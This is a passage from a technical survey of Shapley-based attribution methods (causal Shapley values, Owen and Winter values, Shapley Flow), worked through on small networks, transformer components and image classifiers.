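Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from the same do-operator and arrive at marginal values. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number that someone enters into a program. A person's age may affect their income, but typing a different age into a form doesn't change what the form says about income. Setting some of a program's inputs therefore leaves the others with their ordinary distribution, and

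E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, it is already a causal explanation of the algorithm, and computing it requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. Much of the literature accordingly calls marginal values "interventional", which is why Heskes and colleagues use the word "causal" for theirs.

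Janzing and colleagues mainly criticized conditional Shapley values. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with probability one half. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values give X₂ a credit of 1/4, although f never uses it. Marginal values give it 0. Causal values give it 0 if X₁ causes X₂ and 1/4 if X₂ causes X₁. The marginal and causal approaches therefore still differ on an input that affects the output only through its effect on another input in the world.

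They also ran experiments with linear models, taking the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals that quantity by definition. The experiments therefore show that software can estimate the quantity accurately, but not whether it is the right one to estimate.

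*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, contrasts this view with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who defend conditional values for risk management. Like Frye and colleagues, they object to impossible combinations of features, which can produce implausibly large credits when features are highly correlated. The taxonomy recommends that authors always state which value function they use.

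Results about a model can sometimes support conclusions about the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that changing one input of a model while keeping the rest fixed has a nonzero average effect on the prediction if and only if that input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The proof assumes that the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, no relevant variables are missing, no input is an effect of the outcome, and the independences in the data match the causal graph. Without such conditions, a model that predicts drownings can respond to ice cream sales, even though they don't cause drownings.

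The dispute largely disappears for the internal components of a network. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values because the algorithm contains no connection between one input and another. But the algorithm does compute component B from component A, so setting A and running the program changes B. This involves nothing about the outside world. Their reasoning therefore leads to the recomputed value function when it is applied to components.

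The frozen value function suits a narrower question about the output node alone. For that question, A and B are the algorithm's inputs, and we can set each without affecting the other.

### What is easier inside a network

With tabular data, the hard part of causal Shapley values is finding out how the features would respond to an intervention, since few people have a complete causal model of, say, weather and the seasons. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask the user only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. If there is a hidden common cause, setting one member leaves the others in its group unchanged, whereas if the members influence one another, setting one shifts the others as observing it would. Putting all the features in one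 group gives the two extremes of this scheme, which are marginal values under a hidden common cause and conditional values under mutual influence.

The shapr package of Jullum and colleagues implements this scheme. It estimates the distributions it needs from training data, then draws each coalition's missing features group by group in causal order. For the bicycle data, the user specifies the order as long-term trend, season, then weather. The computation can be slow because every group after the first requires a separate draw for each sample. The results also depend on the user's assumptions about hidden causes, which may be impossible to confirm from the data.

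Hidden causes can make v(S) impossible to work out from the data. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) note in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that, with earlier methods, one coalition S with this problem could invalidate the whole calculation after hours of work. They prove that if the effect of setting each feature by itself can be worked out from the data, so can the effect of setting any combination, so it is enough to check the features one at a time.

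When a neural network's weights are available, every equation is known, so nobody has to estimate a causal graph. Researchers can also carry out any intervention by activation patching, which gives v(S) exactly for a given pair of inputs. A component left out of the set of players still responds correctly because it is still part of the program.

The difference is clearest in methods that try to learn the causal structure from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers a causal graph with the PC algorithm, a standard method based on statistical tests of independence. It then estimates the strength of each link by regression and simulates interventions, assuming that each feature is a linear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. Finally, it multiplies each feature's credit by that feature's share of the estimated total causal effect on the target and rescales the credits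 so that they add up.

In one test by Ng and colleagues, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and lead people to drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a credit of 0, while Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating marginal values, gave it 1.95. The zero follows from the multiplication step, since coffee has no path to cancer in the graph. Ng and colleagues count this result as a success for their method, but a model trained on these data may well use coffee consumption as a sign of smoking. The marginal value would then correctly reflect what the model does, which would be useful to someone checking whether it relies on such proxies.

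The results on real data are weaker. One experiment on an irritable bowel syndrome dataset added features to a classifier in the order each method ranked them and measured how well the classifier separated patients from healthy people. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best alternative 0.8589, with standard deviations above 0.02. Causal SHAP also assumes that there are no hidden variables.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does not use coalitions. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the features gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each one's movement changes the output. The causal version splits each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain and a remainder. It credits the explained part to the causes, as an indirect effect, and only the remainder to the feature itself.

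When A and B rise together from 0 to 1 in the small network, ordinary integrated gradients gives 2 to each, as the frozen Shapley values do. In the causal version, A gets 2 directly and 2 through B, and B gets 0, because A explains all of B's movement. Michiels and colleagues list this concentration of credit on root causes as a limitation because it may underrate components in the middle.

The method is much faster than causal Shapley values. Michiels and colleagues used it on datasets with up to 6,941 genes, while the bicycle example of Heskes and colleagues had seven features. In simulations with a known causal model, the method ranked the root causes almost exactly by their true effects, slightly better than causal Shapley values did. The user must supply the causal graph, and a second model must learn how each feature depends on its causes. Removing or reversing edges in the graph worsened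 the results, while adding false edges did little harm. A hidden common cause distorts the credits, because its influence ends up in a feature's direct effect. In a neural network, the second model is unnecessary, because backpropagation gives the exact rate at which B changes with A.

They describe both their method and causal Shapley values as true to the data rather than to the model, and unsuited to debugging a model's peculiarities. This description of causal Shapley values is accurate when the players are features of the world, but when the players are components of the model, the causal relations are the model's own, so the calculation is true to the model.

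The number of coalitions to evaluate remains a difficulty. Witter and colleagues reduce it by identifying redundant interventions. If every path from A to the output passes through B, then once B is set, setting A as well makes no difference, so the two coalitions have the same value. Depending on the graph, the number of distinct values for n players ranges from about n to 2ⁿ. A transformer is at the upper end of this range because each head and MLP block has its own edge to the output, which no other component can block. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so all 2¹⁵⁶ coalitions remain, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶.

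## Owen values and the grouping of components

Many of those 2¹⁵⁶ coalitions switch on an arbitrary handful of heads in every layer. Owen (1977), in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, proposed a version of the Shapley value that leaves out most such coalitions. It applies when the players already belong to groups, as members of a parliament belong to parties. It keeps only the orders in which each group's members join consecutively, and weights these orders equally. The Owen value is therefore another random-order value, but its restriction on orders comes from the groups rather than from cause and effect.

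Suppose there are m groups, and player i belongs to a group with b members. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give a formula equivalent to

Owᵢ = Σ Σ [|R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m!] × [|S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b!] × [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)]

The outer sum runs over every set R of groups other than i's, and Q is the set of all players in R's groups. The inner sum runs over every set S of i's fellow group members. The first factor is the probability that exactly the groups in R join before i's group when the groups join in random order. The second is the probability that exactly the members in S join before i within the group. If every player forms its own group, or all of them form a single group, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value.

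The same credits can be calculated in two steps, which Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe as bargaining first among the groups and then within each group. The first step treats each group as a single player and divides the total among the groups by the Shapley value. The second step divides each group's share among its members, again by the Shapley value. This requires a value for each subset K of the group, which is the Shapley value K would get if it replaced the whole group in the first step. The members' shares therefore add up to the group's Shapley value from the first step. The members' ordinary Shapley values generally don't add up to this amount.

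Owen kept Shapley's efficiency, null player and additivity axioms (additivity is the part of linearity that concerns sums) and replaced symmetry with two narrower conditions. Two members of the same group get equal credit if they make the same difference to every coalition, and two groups get equal totals if they are interchangeable as units. Two players in different groups can get different credit even if they make the same difference to every coalition.

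### Three heads grouped in different ways

Grouping changes nothing in the four-node network, because its two players can only be separate or together. The smallest useful example has three players, heads A1, A2 and B. A1 and A2 do the same job, B reads from either of them, and only B writes to the output. The output is 1 if B and at least one of A1 and A2 are on, and 0 otherwise.

In each of the six orders, one head raises the output from 0 to 1. If B joins second or third, that head is B, because at least one of A1 and A2 is already on. If B joins first, it is the head that joins next. B therefore gets 4/6 of the credit, and A1 and A2 get 1/6 each.

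| Groups | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| {A1, A2} and {B} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {A1, B} and {A2} | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Grouping A1 with A2 rules out the two orders in which B joins between them. B raised the output in both, and it does so in only two of the four orders that remain. Grouping A1 with B instead rules out the two orders in which A2 joins second. One of these, (B, A2, A1), is the only order in which A2 raises the output, so A2's credit falls to 0 even though it does the same job as A1.

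The two-step calculation shows why A1 and B divide their group's share unequally. The pair gets the full value of 1, because A2 adds nothing whether the pair is on or off. If A1 alone stood in for the pair, it would get 0, since A1 and A2 achieve nothing without B. If B alone stood in, it would form a working pair with A2 and get 1/2. The subsets {A1}, {B} and {A1, B} are worth 0, 1/2 and 1, and the Shapley value of this game gives 1/4 to A1 and 3/4 to B.

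Every row of the table uses the same network. In *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to rules of this kind for explaining AI, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) caution that changing how players are combined into units changes the game itself, so the resulting scores are not directly comparable. It would be a mistake to say that B "rose" from 1/2 to 3/4, because the two scores come from different games.

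A good argument for the first grouping comes from finance. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a credit model that uses income, the number of payments less than three months late, and the number more than three months late. A bank could record the same history as the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, and with the formula adjusted, the model would give the same predictions. In their example, the applicant has 40 payments more than three months late and no shorter delays, and either the late payments or the income is enough to push the score from about 0 to about 1. Under the first recording, the late payments have an ordinary Shapley value of about 1/2. Under the second, each of the three inputs is enough by itself, so each gets about 1/3 and the two late-payment inputs together get about 2/3. If those two inputs form a group,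 the group gets about 1/2 either way. Chen and colleagues show that a group's credit is unaffected by any reversible recoding of its members.

A1 and A2 can be treated the same way. If a single head A replaced them, A and B would each get 1/2. Splitting A into two interchangeable copies reduces the copies' combined ordinary credit to 1/3, and grouping them restores it to 1/2. This is a reason to group components that are really parts of one unit. It does not support grouping A1 with B, which suits the narrower question of what A2 adds to a pair of heads that are always switched on or off together.

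Someone with no reason to prefer any grouping can average over them. The three ways of splitting these heads into a pair and a single head give A1 credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 0. A1's average is 1/6 and B's is 2/3, which are their ordinary Shapley values. Wiese's lecture slides, *Applied cooperative game theory* (2010), present the general result that the Shapley value is an average of Owen values. This holds for any average in which a grouping's weight depends only on the sizes of its groups. Such an average treats all players alike, so it satisfies ordinary symmetry as well as the other axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies them all.

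### Groups within groups

Owen also suggested nesting the groups, and Winter (1989) developed this idea in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*. *Implementation of the Levels Structure Value* (Vidal-Puga, 2002) gives the example of the European Parliament, where members belong to parties and parties of similar ideology form larger alliances. Winter's value averages over the orders in which the members of every group, at every level, join consecutively. The credits inside any group still add up to what the group would get as a single player at its level.

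Vidal-Puga also cites a simple justification of Winter's value by Calvo, Lasaga and Winter. It is the only efficient rule under which any two groups or single players directly inside the same larger group gain equally from each other's presence. With A1 and B grouped, B gets 3/4 but would get 1/2 if A1 did not exist, and A1 gets 1/4 but would get 0 if B did not exist, so each gains 1/4 from the other.

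Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. Besner (2020), in *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions*, proves that no algorithm can compute every Shapley value in polynomial time. Changing the value of a single coalition changes the credit of each of its members, so an exact calculation must include every coalition. With 50 players, a 3.4 GHz processor would take about 92 hours to go through 2⁵⁰ elementary steps, and a processor 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more players in the same time. With nested groups, most coalitions are left out of the calculation. Besner shows that Winter's value can then be computed exactly in polynomial time, provided that every group divides into at least two subgroups but no more than a fixed number.

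*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) uses nested groups to explain image classifiers and lists the terms for some small cases. Suppose six players form the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The ordinary Shapley value of player 1 averages its marginal contributions to 32 coalitions. Its Owen value uses only eight, because player 2 is either included or left out, and each of the other two groups is included or left out as a whole.

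For GPT-2 small, grouping the 156 heads and MLP blocks by layer gives 12 groups of 13. About 201 million coalitions leave at most one layer partly on. This is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁵⁶ possible coalitions, but each one still requires a run of the network. Splitting each group in two, and each half in two again, reduces the number much further. Rashid and colleagues show that the number of evaluations for a balanced binary tree grows as 4ᵈ, where d is the tree's depth. Such a tree has 2ᵈ players at the bottom, so the number of evaluations grows only as the square of the number of players. By their recurrence, a tree of depth 8, which has room for 256 components, needs 43,690 evaluations besides those with everything on and everything off.

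### How much the hierarchy matters in images

Image classifiers are a good place to test nested groups, because an image has too many pixels for ordinary Shapley values and neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object. ShapBPT starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the lowest combined score for colour range, area and perimeter, until one region covers the whole image. It then works back down this tree of merges, splitting the region with the largest credit at each step until it has used a fixed number of model evaluations. Pixels in an unsplit region share its credit equally.

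Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with one that cuts the image into ever smaller rectangles. Both used the same Owen formula, models and number of evaluations, so any difference in results came from the hierarchy. The tree built from the image did better on most measures across seven experiments with several kinds of network. Some measures tracked how the model's output changed as the highest-ranked pixels were added or removed, and others compared the highlighted region with the true outline of the object. However, the rectangular tree did slightly better with a standard ResNet50 classifier when pixels were added.

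Another test on 100 images changed only the rule for merging regions. Ignoring colour reduced the best overlap with the true outline by 24.4%, while ignoring the perimeter reduced it by 3.8%. Twenty graduate students ranked explanations of four images by helpfulness. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of rankings and the rectangles first in 6%, but ShapBPT's lead over the other two methods was not significant at the 5% level.

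These results don't show which hierarchy gives more accurate credits. One experiment replaced the network with an artificial model whose output is the proportion of the object's pixels that are visible. In that model, a pixel's contribution doesn't depend on which other pixels are visible, so every hierarchy gives the same credits if the calculation runs to the end. ShapBPT did better there only because it reached the object's edges in fewer evaluations. In a real network, pixels interact, and two hierarchies can give different credits even after a complete calculation, as the three heads show. Overlap with the object's outline can't show which credits are more accurate, because a classifier may rely on only part of the object or on its background.

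Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use both the model and the image to form groups. Their method finds small segments with an edge detector, shows the model each segment separately, and merges neighbours that receive similar scores. On photographs from ImageNet-S50, O-Shap had the best average overlap with the object's outline, 0.3375 against 0.2780 for SHAP without groups. SHAP better matched the box drawn around the object, 0.6149 against 0.4707. For ResNet50, O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image and SHAP took 3.65, but an older hierarchical method, h-SHAP, took 0.48.

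Those numbers compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap's segments with rectangles and with a standard method of grouping pixels by colour and position, but they showed only heatmaps. O-Shap's highlighted regions follow the objects more closely in these heatmaps. ShapBPT's controlled comparison is therefore better evidence that the hierarchy matters.

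Zhou and colleagues also argue that their hierarchy is consistent, meaning that if the model recognizes an object in a segment, it will recognize it in any larger segment containing that one. Their proof assumes that the score of a merged segment is roughly the average of its parts' scores, which neural networks don't guarantee. For example, the output is 0 with A1 or B alone and 1 with both. A rule that merges units with similar individual scores also could not choose among the three heads, since each scores 0 by itself.

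The same example shows a flaw in the symmetry axiom in *O-Shap*. As written, the axiom requires equal credit for two members of a group if they make the same difference alongside other members of that group, even if they make different contributions to coalitions that include outsiders. A1 and B meet this condition when they form a group, yet their Owen values are 1/4 and 3/4. Owen's own condition avoids the problem by considering every coalition. The flaw doesn't affect the measurements, but it undermines the paper's claim that its axioms single out the Owen value.

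### Events and their features

In other cases the groups are part of the data. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) explain networks that predict links from a history of timed events, such as users editing Wikipedia pages. They first compute a Shapley value for each event, then divide it among the event's features, its timestamp and the node it came from, using the Owen value with one group per event. If they used ordinary Shapley values for all these parts, the credits inside an event would not generally add up to the event's credit.

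An exact calculation would again be too slow, so they estimate each step by sampling. They draw 550 random sets of other events and combine them with sampled sets of parts of the event being divided. Dividing one event's credit still took about 50 seconds, while computing the credits of whole events took about 1.8 seconds per prediction, so they divided only the three highest-ranked events in their comparisons.

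Sussek and Heindorf tested how well the predictions held up when only the highest-ranked events or features remained. Across several datasets and measures, the version with Owen values had a mean rank of 1.58 among four methods, compared with 2.19 for the version with whole events and 2.92 and 3.31 for the two existing methods. Owen values probably did better partly because they make it possible to keep one useful feature of an event and discard the rest.

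More convincing evidence is that the Owen values helped to find a programming error. In an artificial dataset, the network had to predict the current time from only the time differences between events, which were always 1. It should have failed but was highly accurate. One event had a large Shapley value, and its Owen values attributed most of this to the features of a node, which were all zero and should have carried no information. Sussek and Heindorf then read the code and found that when a node had no earlier events, the program filled the gap with dummy events at time 0. The time difference between these and the node's latest event revealed the current time. Reading the code confirmed the explanation independently, which is rarely possible for a heatmap.

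### Choosing groups in a transformer

A transformer's components can be grouped in several ways, and each grouping needs its own justification. When the Owen value divides credit within one group, it assumes that every other group is either entirely on or entirely off. A grouping is therefore easiest to defend when its members form a unit in the program, or when the question is about the group as a whole.

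**Layers.** Grouping by layer suits questions such as how much the fifth layer contributes and how its heads share that contribution. But heads in the same layer don't necessarily work together. They can't use each other's output, so heads that work in sequence, such as A1 and B, have to be in different layers. The credits also depend on where training placed each head. If A1 and A2 are in the same layer, B gets 1/2. If they are in different layers, each of the three heads is in its own group and B gets 2/3, even though the computation is the same.

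An attention head's query, key and value inputs resemble the parts of an event, because the head combines all three into a single output. If they form a group, their credits add up to the credit of the head's inputs taken together. (Saurez and colleagues don't need groups because they consider only one head.) The query and key could reasonably form a smaller group within this one, since together they determine where the head attends. Edges from earlier components can then form another level below each input.

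**Token positions.** If each component has a separate copy at every position, as in the graphs of Haklay and colleagues, there are two natural ways to group the copies. The first groups all copies of a component, which is justified because they share weights. This divides the component's credit among positions, so opposite effects that cancel in the component's total still show up in the credits of its copies. The second groups everything at one position and shows how much that position matters. This makes sense only if the position plays the same role in the clean and corrupted inputs.

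Clustering components from data could reveal units that the architecture doesn't show, but the result depends on how similarity is defined. Grouping heads by similar outputs would put A1 with A2, whereas grouping heads that have an effect only in combination could put A1 with B. B's credit is 1/2 under the first grouping and 3/4 under the second, though both describe the network correctly. Choosing the groups on separate inputs, before computing any credits, would at least prevent researchers from picking the grouping that gives the answer they prefer. Reporting the credits under several plausible groupings would show which conclusions depend on the choice.

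Edges are harder to group than components because every edge has both a sender and a receiver. In the four-node network, A→Y could be grouped with A→B, as what A sends, or with B→Y, as what Y receives. The Owen value allows only one of these groupings at a time, so it guarantees that credits add up to group totals for senders or for receivers, but not both. Shapley Flow, which reduces to the Owen value on trees, credits the edges directly and makes the totals match on both sides of every node.

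## Shapley Flow and credit on edges and paths

When one component passes a signal to another, a rule that credits components has to assign the credit to one or both of them. In the four-node network, part of A's signal reaches Y through B, and the methods so far credit that route to A, to B, or partly to each. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both make the pavement wet, but the model depends directly only on the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric values give it all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal values split the credit, so a feature can get less simply because the graph also contains features downstream of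 it.

Crediting edges avoids this competition. The edges A→B and B→Y are in series, so both can get full credit for the same signal, just as two sections of a pipe carry the same water.

### Edges as channels

In Shapley Flow, an edge delivers the sender's value to one receiver. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes the mechanism in terms of memory slots. Every node stores the last value it received from each of its parents, starting with the corrupted values. Updating an edge sends the sender's current value along that edge alone, and the receiver recomputes its output from the values it now holds. Two children of the same node can therefore hold different values for it if only one has received an update.

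An edge that has not been updated behaves like an ablated edge, since the receiver still uses the sender's corrupted value. In the four-node network, every edge holds either its sender's old value or its new one. Larger graphs also produce partly updated values. If a node has two parents and only one has sent an update, the node passes on a value that reflects only that update. Its outgoing edges then need another update when the second parent's update arrives.

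A history lists edge updates in the order they happen. It takes the place of a coalition, and ν(h) is the output after the updates in h. Unlike in a coalition, the order can matter. After the updates x→A, A→B and B→Y, the output node holds 1 for B and still holds 0 for A, so Y = 1. The same updates in reverse order leave Y at 0, because B sends its value to Y before receiving anything new.

In the first of these histories, the output node combines B = 1 with A = 0, which never happens in the original network. But A is 1 at that point, and B is 1 because it received a 1 from A. Shapley Flow never forces a component to a value that its inputs don't produce. The frozen and recomputed value functions both force B to such a value when B is on and A is off.

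### Boundaries and axioms

A boundary divides the nodes into a data side D and a model side F. The inputs belong to D, the output belongs to F, and no edge runs from F back to D. The edges that cross from D to F form a cut, and any message that crosses it takes full effect on the output immediately. In the four-node network, F can contain Y alone, with the cut {A→Y, B→Y}; B and Y, with the cut {A→B, A→Y}; or A, B and Y, with the cut {x→A}.

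Wang and colleagues adapt three of Shapley's axioms to this setting and add a fourth:

- **Efficiency:** the credits of the edges in every cut add up to the difference between the clean and the corrupted output.
- **Linearity:** this carries over from Shapley's list, with a payoff function on histories in place of the value function.
- **Dummy edge:** an edge gets zero credit if updating it never changes the output, whatever permitted updates came before.
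- **Boundary consistency:** an edge that belongs to two cuts gets the same credit in both.

Without boundary consistency, drawing part of a model in more detail could change the credit of edges further upstream, even though the model is the same.

### Histories that don't fit every boundary

Averaging over every possible history would violate boundary consistency, even in the four-node network. Suppose the model is Y alone. After x→A updates, three updates remain, and A→B must come before B→Y.

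| Order after x→A | Credit to A→Y | Credit to B→Y |
|---|---|---|
| A→Y, A→B, B→Y | 1 | 3 |
| A→B, B→Y, A→Y | 3 | 1 |
| A→B, A→Y, B→Y | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5/3 | 7/3 |

If B is part of the model, there are only two edges to order, A→B and A→Y. Each adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so each gets 2. A→Y belongs to both cuts, but it would get 5/3 in one and 2 in the other.

The conflict comes from the last order in the table, where A→Y delivers its message after B has received a new value but before B has passed it on. This can't happen when B is inside the model, because B then responds immediately. Without that order, A→Y gets 2 in both cuts.

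The paper's appendix has a more drastic case, in which one edge gets positive credit in one cut and none in another. An edge d feeds a node with two outgoing edges, b and c, while an edge a reaches the output by a separate route. Since b and c can send their messages only after d, there are eight possible histories. Wang and colleagues define a payoff that rises to 1 if a arrives after exactly one of b and c, and returns to 0 when the other arrives. This happens in two of the eight histories, so averaging over all eight gives 1/4 to a and −1/8 each to b and c.

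Now suppose the node that d feeds is inside the model. Updating d triggers b and c together, so a cannot be updated between them. The payoff stays at 0, so a becomes a dummy edge and must get zero credit.

The payoff in this example depends on the order in which messages arrived, unlike the output of an ordinary network. But an ordinary function can produce the same conflict. If the output is 1 whenever a is on together with exactly one of b and c, the eight histories again give 1/4, −1/8 and −1/8, and edge a again becomes a dummy when the node is moved into the model.

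Shapley Flow therefore uses only boundary-consistent histories. A history is boundary-consistent if some fully detailed sequence of updates is compatible both with it and with a history on every other boundary. Four of the eight histories qualify, namely those in which a comes before d or after both b and c.

### The depth-first algorithm

Depth-first search produces exactly these histories. The search starts at the input, follows one outgoing edge, and updates the node at the other end. It immediately continues from that node in the same way until it reaches the output. It then returns to the most recent node with an unfollowed outgoing edge and takes that edge. If a graph has several inputs, the algorithm first adds a source node that feeds them all.

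Each arrival at the output completes a path. The path gets credit for the change in output that its arrival causes, and the algorithm averages these credits over all orderings of the outgoing edges at each node. If Π is the set of path orders that depth-first search can produce, the credit for path p is

φ(p) = (1/|Π|) × Σ [ν(paths up to and including p) − ν(paths before p)]

where the sum runs over the orders in Π, and ν evaluates the network after the edge updates along the listed paths. The credit for an edge is the sum over the paths that contain it:

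φ(e) = Σ φ(p), over all paths p that include e

The first formula has the same form as the ordinary Shapley value, with paths as the players, but Π leaves out many orders. This is because once the search reaches a node, it follows every path onward from that node before it follows any others.

This also explains why the credits are boundary consistent. Whenever a node receives a new value, all its outgoing edges deliver their messages before any unrelated edge does. The upstream edges therefore have the same effect on the output whether the node is drawn separately or hidden inside the model.

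In the four-node network, the search order can vary only after x→A, when either of A's two outgoing edges can go first. If A→Y goes first, Y rises from 0 to 1, and the path through B then raises it to 4. If A→B goes first, the search continues along B→Y, which raises Y to 1, and A→Y then raises it to 4.

| Order at A | Credit to x→A→Y | Credit to x→A→B→Y |
|---|---|---|
| A→Y first | 1 | 3 |
| A→B first | 3 | 1 |
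| Average | 2 | 2 |

The edge x→A lies on both paths and gets 4. The other three edges lie on one path each and get 2.

Causal Shapley values split the second path's contribution of 2 between A and B. In Shapley Flow, B can't change until the edge A→B passes on A's new value, so the path gets credit for the whole 2.

The axioms also imply flow conservation, which means that the credit entering any node between the input and the output equals the credit leaving it. Moving such a node from the model side to the data side replaces its incoming edges in the cut with its outgoing edges, and the total stays the same. For example, the cuts {A→B, A→Y} and {A→Y, B→Y} both add up to 4, and A→Y has the same credit in each, so A→B and B→Y must have equal credit.

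### Edges that carry nothing

Shapley Flow avoids the jump that Heskes and colleagues found in asymmetric values. In the earlier variant of the network, B gets its input from x and the edge A→B has zero weight. Adding that edge to the graph changed the asymmetric values from 2 and 2 to 1 and 3. Under Shapley Flow, the paths x→A→Y and x→B→Y get 2 each whether or not the graph includes A→B, and the path through A→B gets 0.

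This is true of any edge that has no effect on its receiver. When the search follows such an edge, the receiver's value stays the same, so the receiver only repeats messages it has already sent. The extra edge also does not make any order of the sender's other edges more likely, since the algorithm averages over all orderings. A transformer's graph can therefore include every downstream edge, even if many have no effect, without changing the credit of the rest.

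### Why there is only one solution

Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only way of crediting edges that satisfies all four axioms. Their proof starts with simple payoff functions, each defined by a list of updates O that ends with an edge in the cut. The payoff is 1 for every history that begins with O and 0 for all others. Only the last edge in O can change this payoff, so the dummy axiom gives zero to all the other edges in the cut, and efficiency gives the whole amount to that last edge. Any payoff function on the permitted histories can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines all the credits.

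This argument uses no symmetry axiom, because only one edge in each simple game can get credit. Equal treatment comes from the efficiency axiom instead. In a simple game, some complete histories end with a payoff of 1 and others with 0, so there is no single total to divide. The paper defines the total as the equally weighted average payoff over all permitted histories.

For an actual network, every complete history ends at the clean output, and efficiency reduces to the version in the list above. That version doesn't determine a unique answer. If we always updated A→Y first, A→Y would get 1, A→B and B→Y would get 3 each, and x→A would get 4. Every cut would still add up to 4, and the rule would also satisfy the other three axioms. Choosing 2 and 2 over 1 and 3 therefore depends on weighting the histories equally, just as the choice between asymmetric and ordinary Shapley values depends on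 how we weight the orders.

### Node values from different cuts

Wang and colleagues define a node's credit as the sum of the credits on its outgoing edges. In the four-node network, this gives 4 to x, 4 to A and 2 to B. These numbers don't add up to 4 because the signal through B is counted once at each node it passes. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure of efficiency. It is a good reason not to add node totals, but the credits within any one cut still add up correctly.

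Individual cuts give some of the node values from earlier sections.

| Model side | Credits on the cut | Corresponding node values |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and Y | x→A = 4 | Asymmetric, with B recomputed: A = 4, B = 0 |
| B and Y | A→B = 2, A→Y = 2 | None, since both edges belong to A |
| Y | A→Y = 2, B→Y = 2 | Ordinary, with B frozen: A = 2, B = 2 |

This helps explain the dispute over marginal and conditional values. Marginal values treat only the last stage as the model, so they show which features that stage uses directly. When causes join before their effects, the model effectively includes everything downstream of the causes. Wang and colleagues fit ordinary conditional values into the same scheme by adding an imputed copy of each feature. Every original feature feeds all the copies, and the model side contains the copies and the original model. A feature that the original model ignores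 can then get credit because it helps impute the others. On this account, each rule describes some model correctly, and the disagreement is over which model to explain.

The match in the last row of the table is partly due to the small size of the network. In general, the credits are guaranteed to match ordinary Shapley values only in a flat graph, where one source feeds every player and every player feeds the output. Suppose we add a component C to the four-node network, with edges x→C and C→Y. Depth-first search can update C before or after both of A's routes, but never between them. Ordinary Shapley values also average over the orders in which C joins between A and B. The credits on the last cut can then differ from ordinary Shapley values, because A and B behave like members of a group.

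In a tree, this restriction on the orders produces the Owen value exactly. Suppose the source feeds one node per group, each group's node feeds its members, and the members feed the output. Depth-first search finishes one group before it starts the next, so it produces the orders that Owen allows, with equal weights. For example, if heads A1 and A2 from the previous section form one branch and B forms another, the search can begin with either branch and visit A1 and A2 in either order, which gives four orders. B completes a working pair in two of them, and A1 and A2 do so in one each, so B gets a credit of 1/2 and A1 and A2 get 1/4 each, as before. Adding more levels to the tree gives Winter's value for nested groups.

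For this case, the paper cites *On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values* (López and Saboya, 2009), which studies the opposite connection, where averaging Owen values gives the Shapley value.

A computation graph is usually not a tree, and its paths can separate and meet again. The routes that signals take then determine the grouping, but someone still has to choose which components to draw as separate nodes.

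### Tests on linear models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on causal graphs of input features. Shapley Flow assumes that the parents of every node except a source fully determine its value, which is rarely true of input features. The authors therefore give each feature an extra parent, a noise node, which accounts for whatever the other parents leave unexplained. For a continuous feature, the noise is the difference between the predicted and the actual value. For a yes-or-no feature, the noise is a number between 0 and 1 that determines the outcome. If the predicted probability of "no" is 0.3, for example, an observed "no" means that the number was between 0 and 0.3. The method draws several numbers from that range and averages the resulting credits.

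The first test used linear models, for which the correct effects are known. One target was a feature's direct effect, which is its coefficient times the change in its value. The other was the total change in output when the feature is set to its new value and the features it affects respond. The paper calls this total the indirect impact, although it includes the direct effect. The datasets were a random graph of ten nodes with linear relationships, a national nutrition survey, and the census income data. The table gives the mean absolute errors on 1,000 test cases per dataset.

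| Method | Direct: random graph | Direct: nutrition | Direct: income | Total: random graph | Total: nutrition | Total: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
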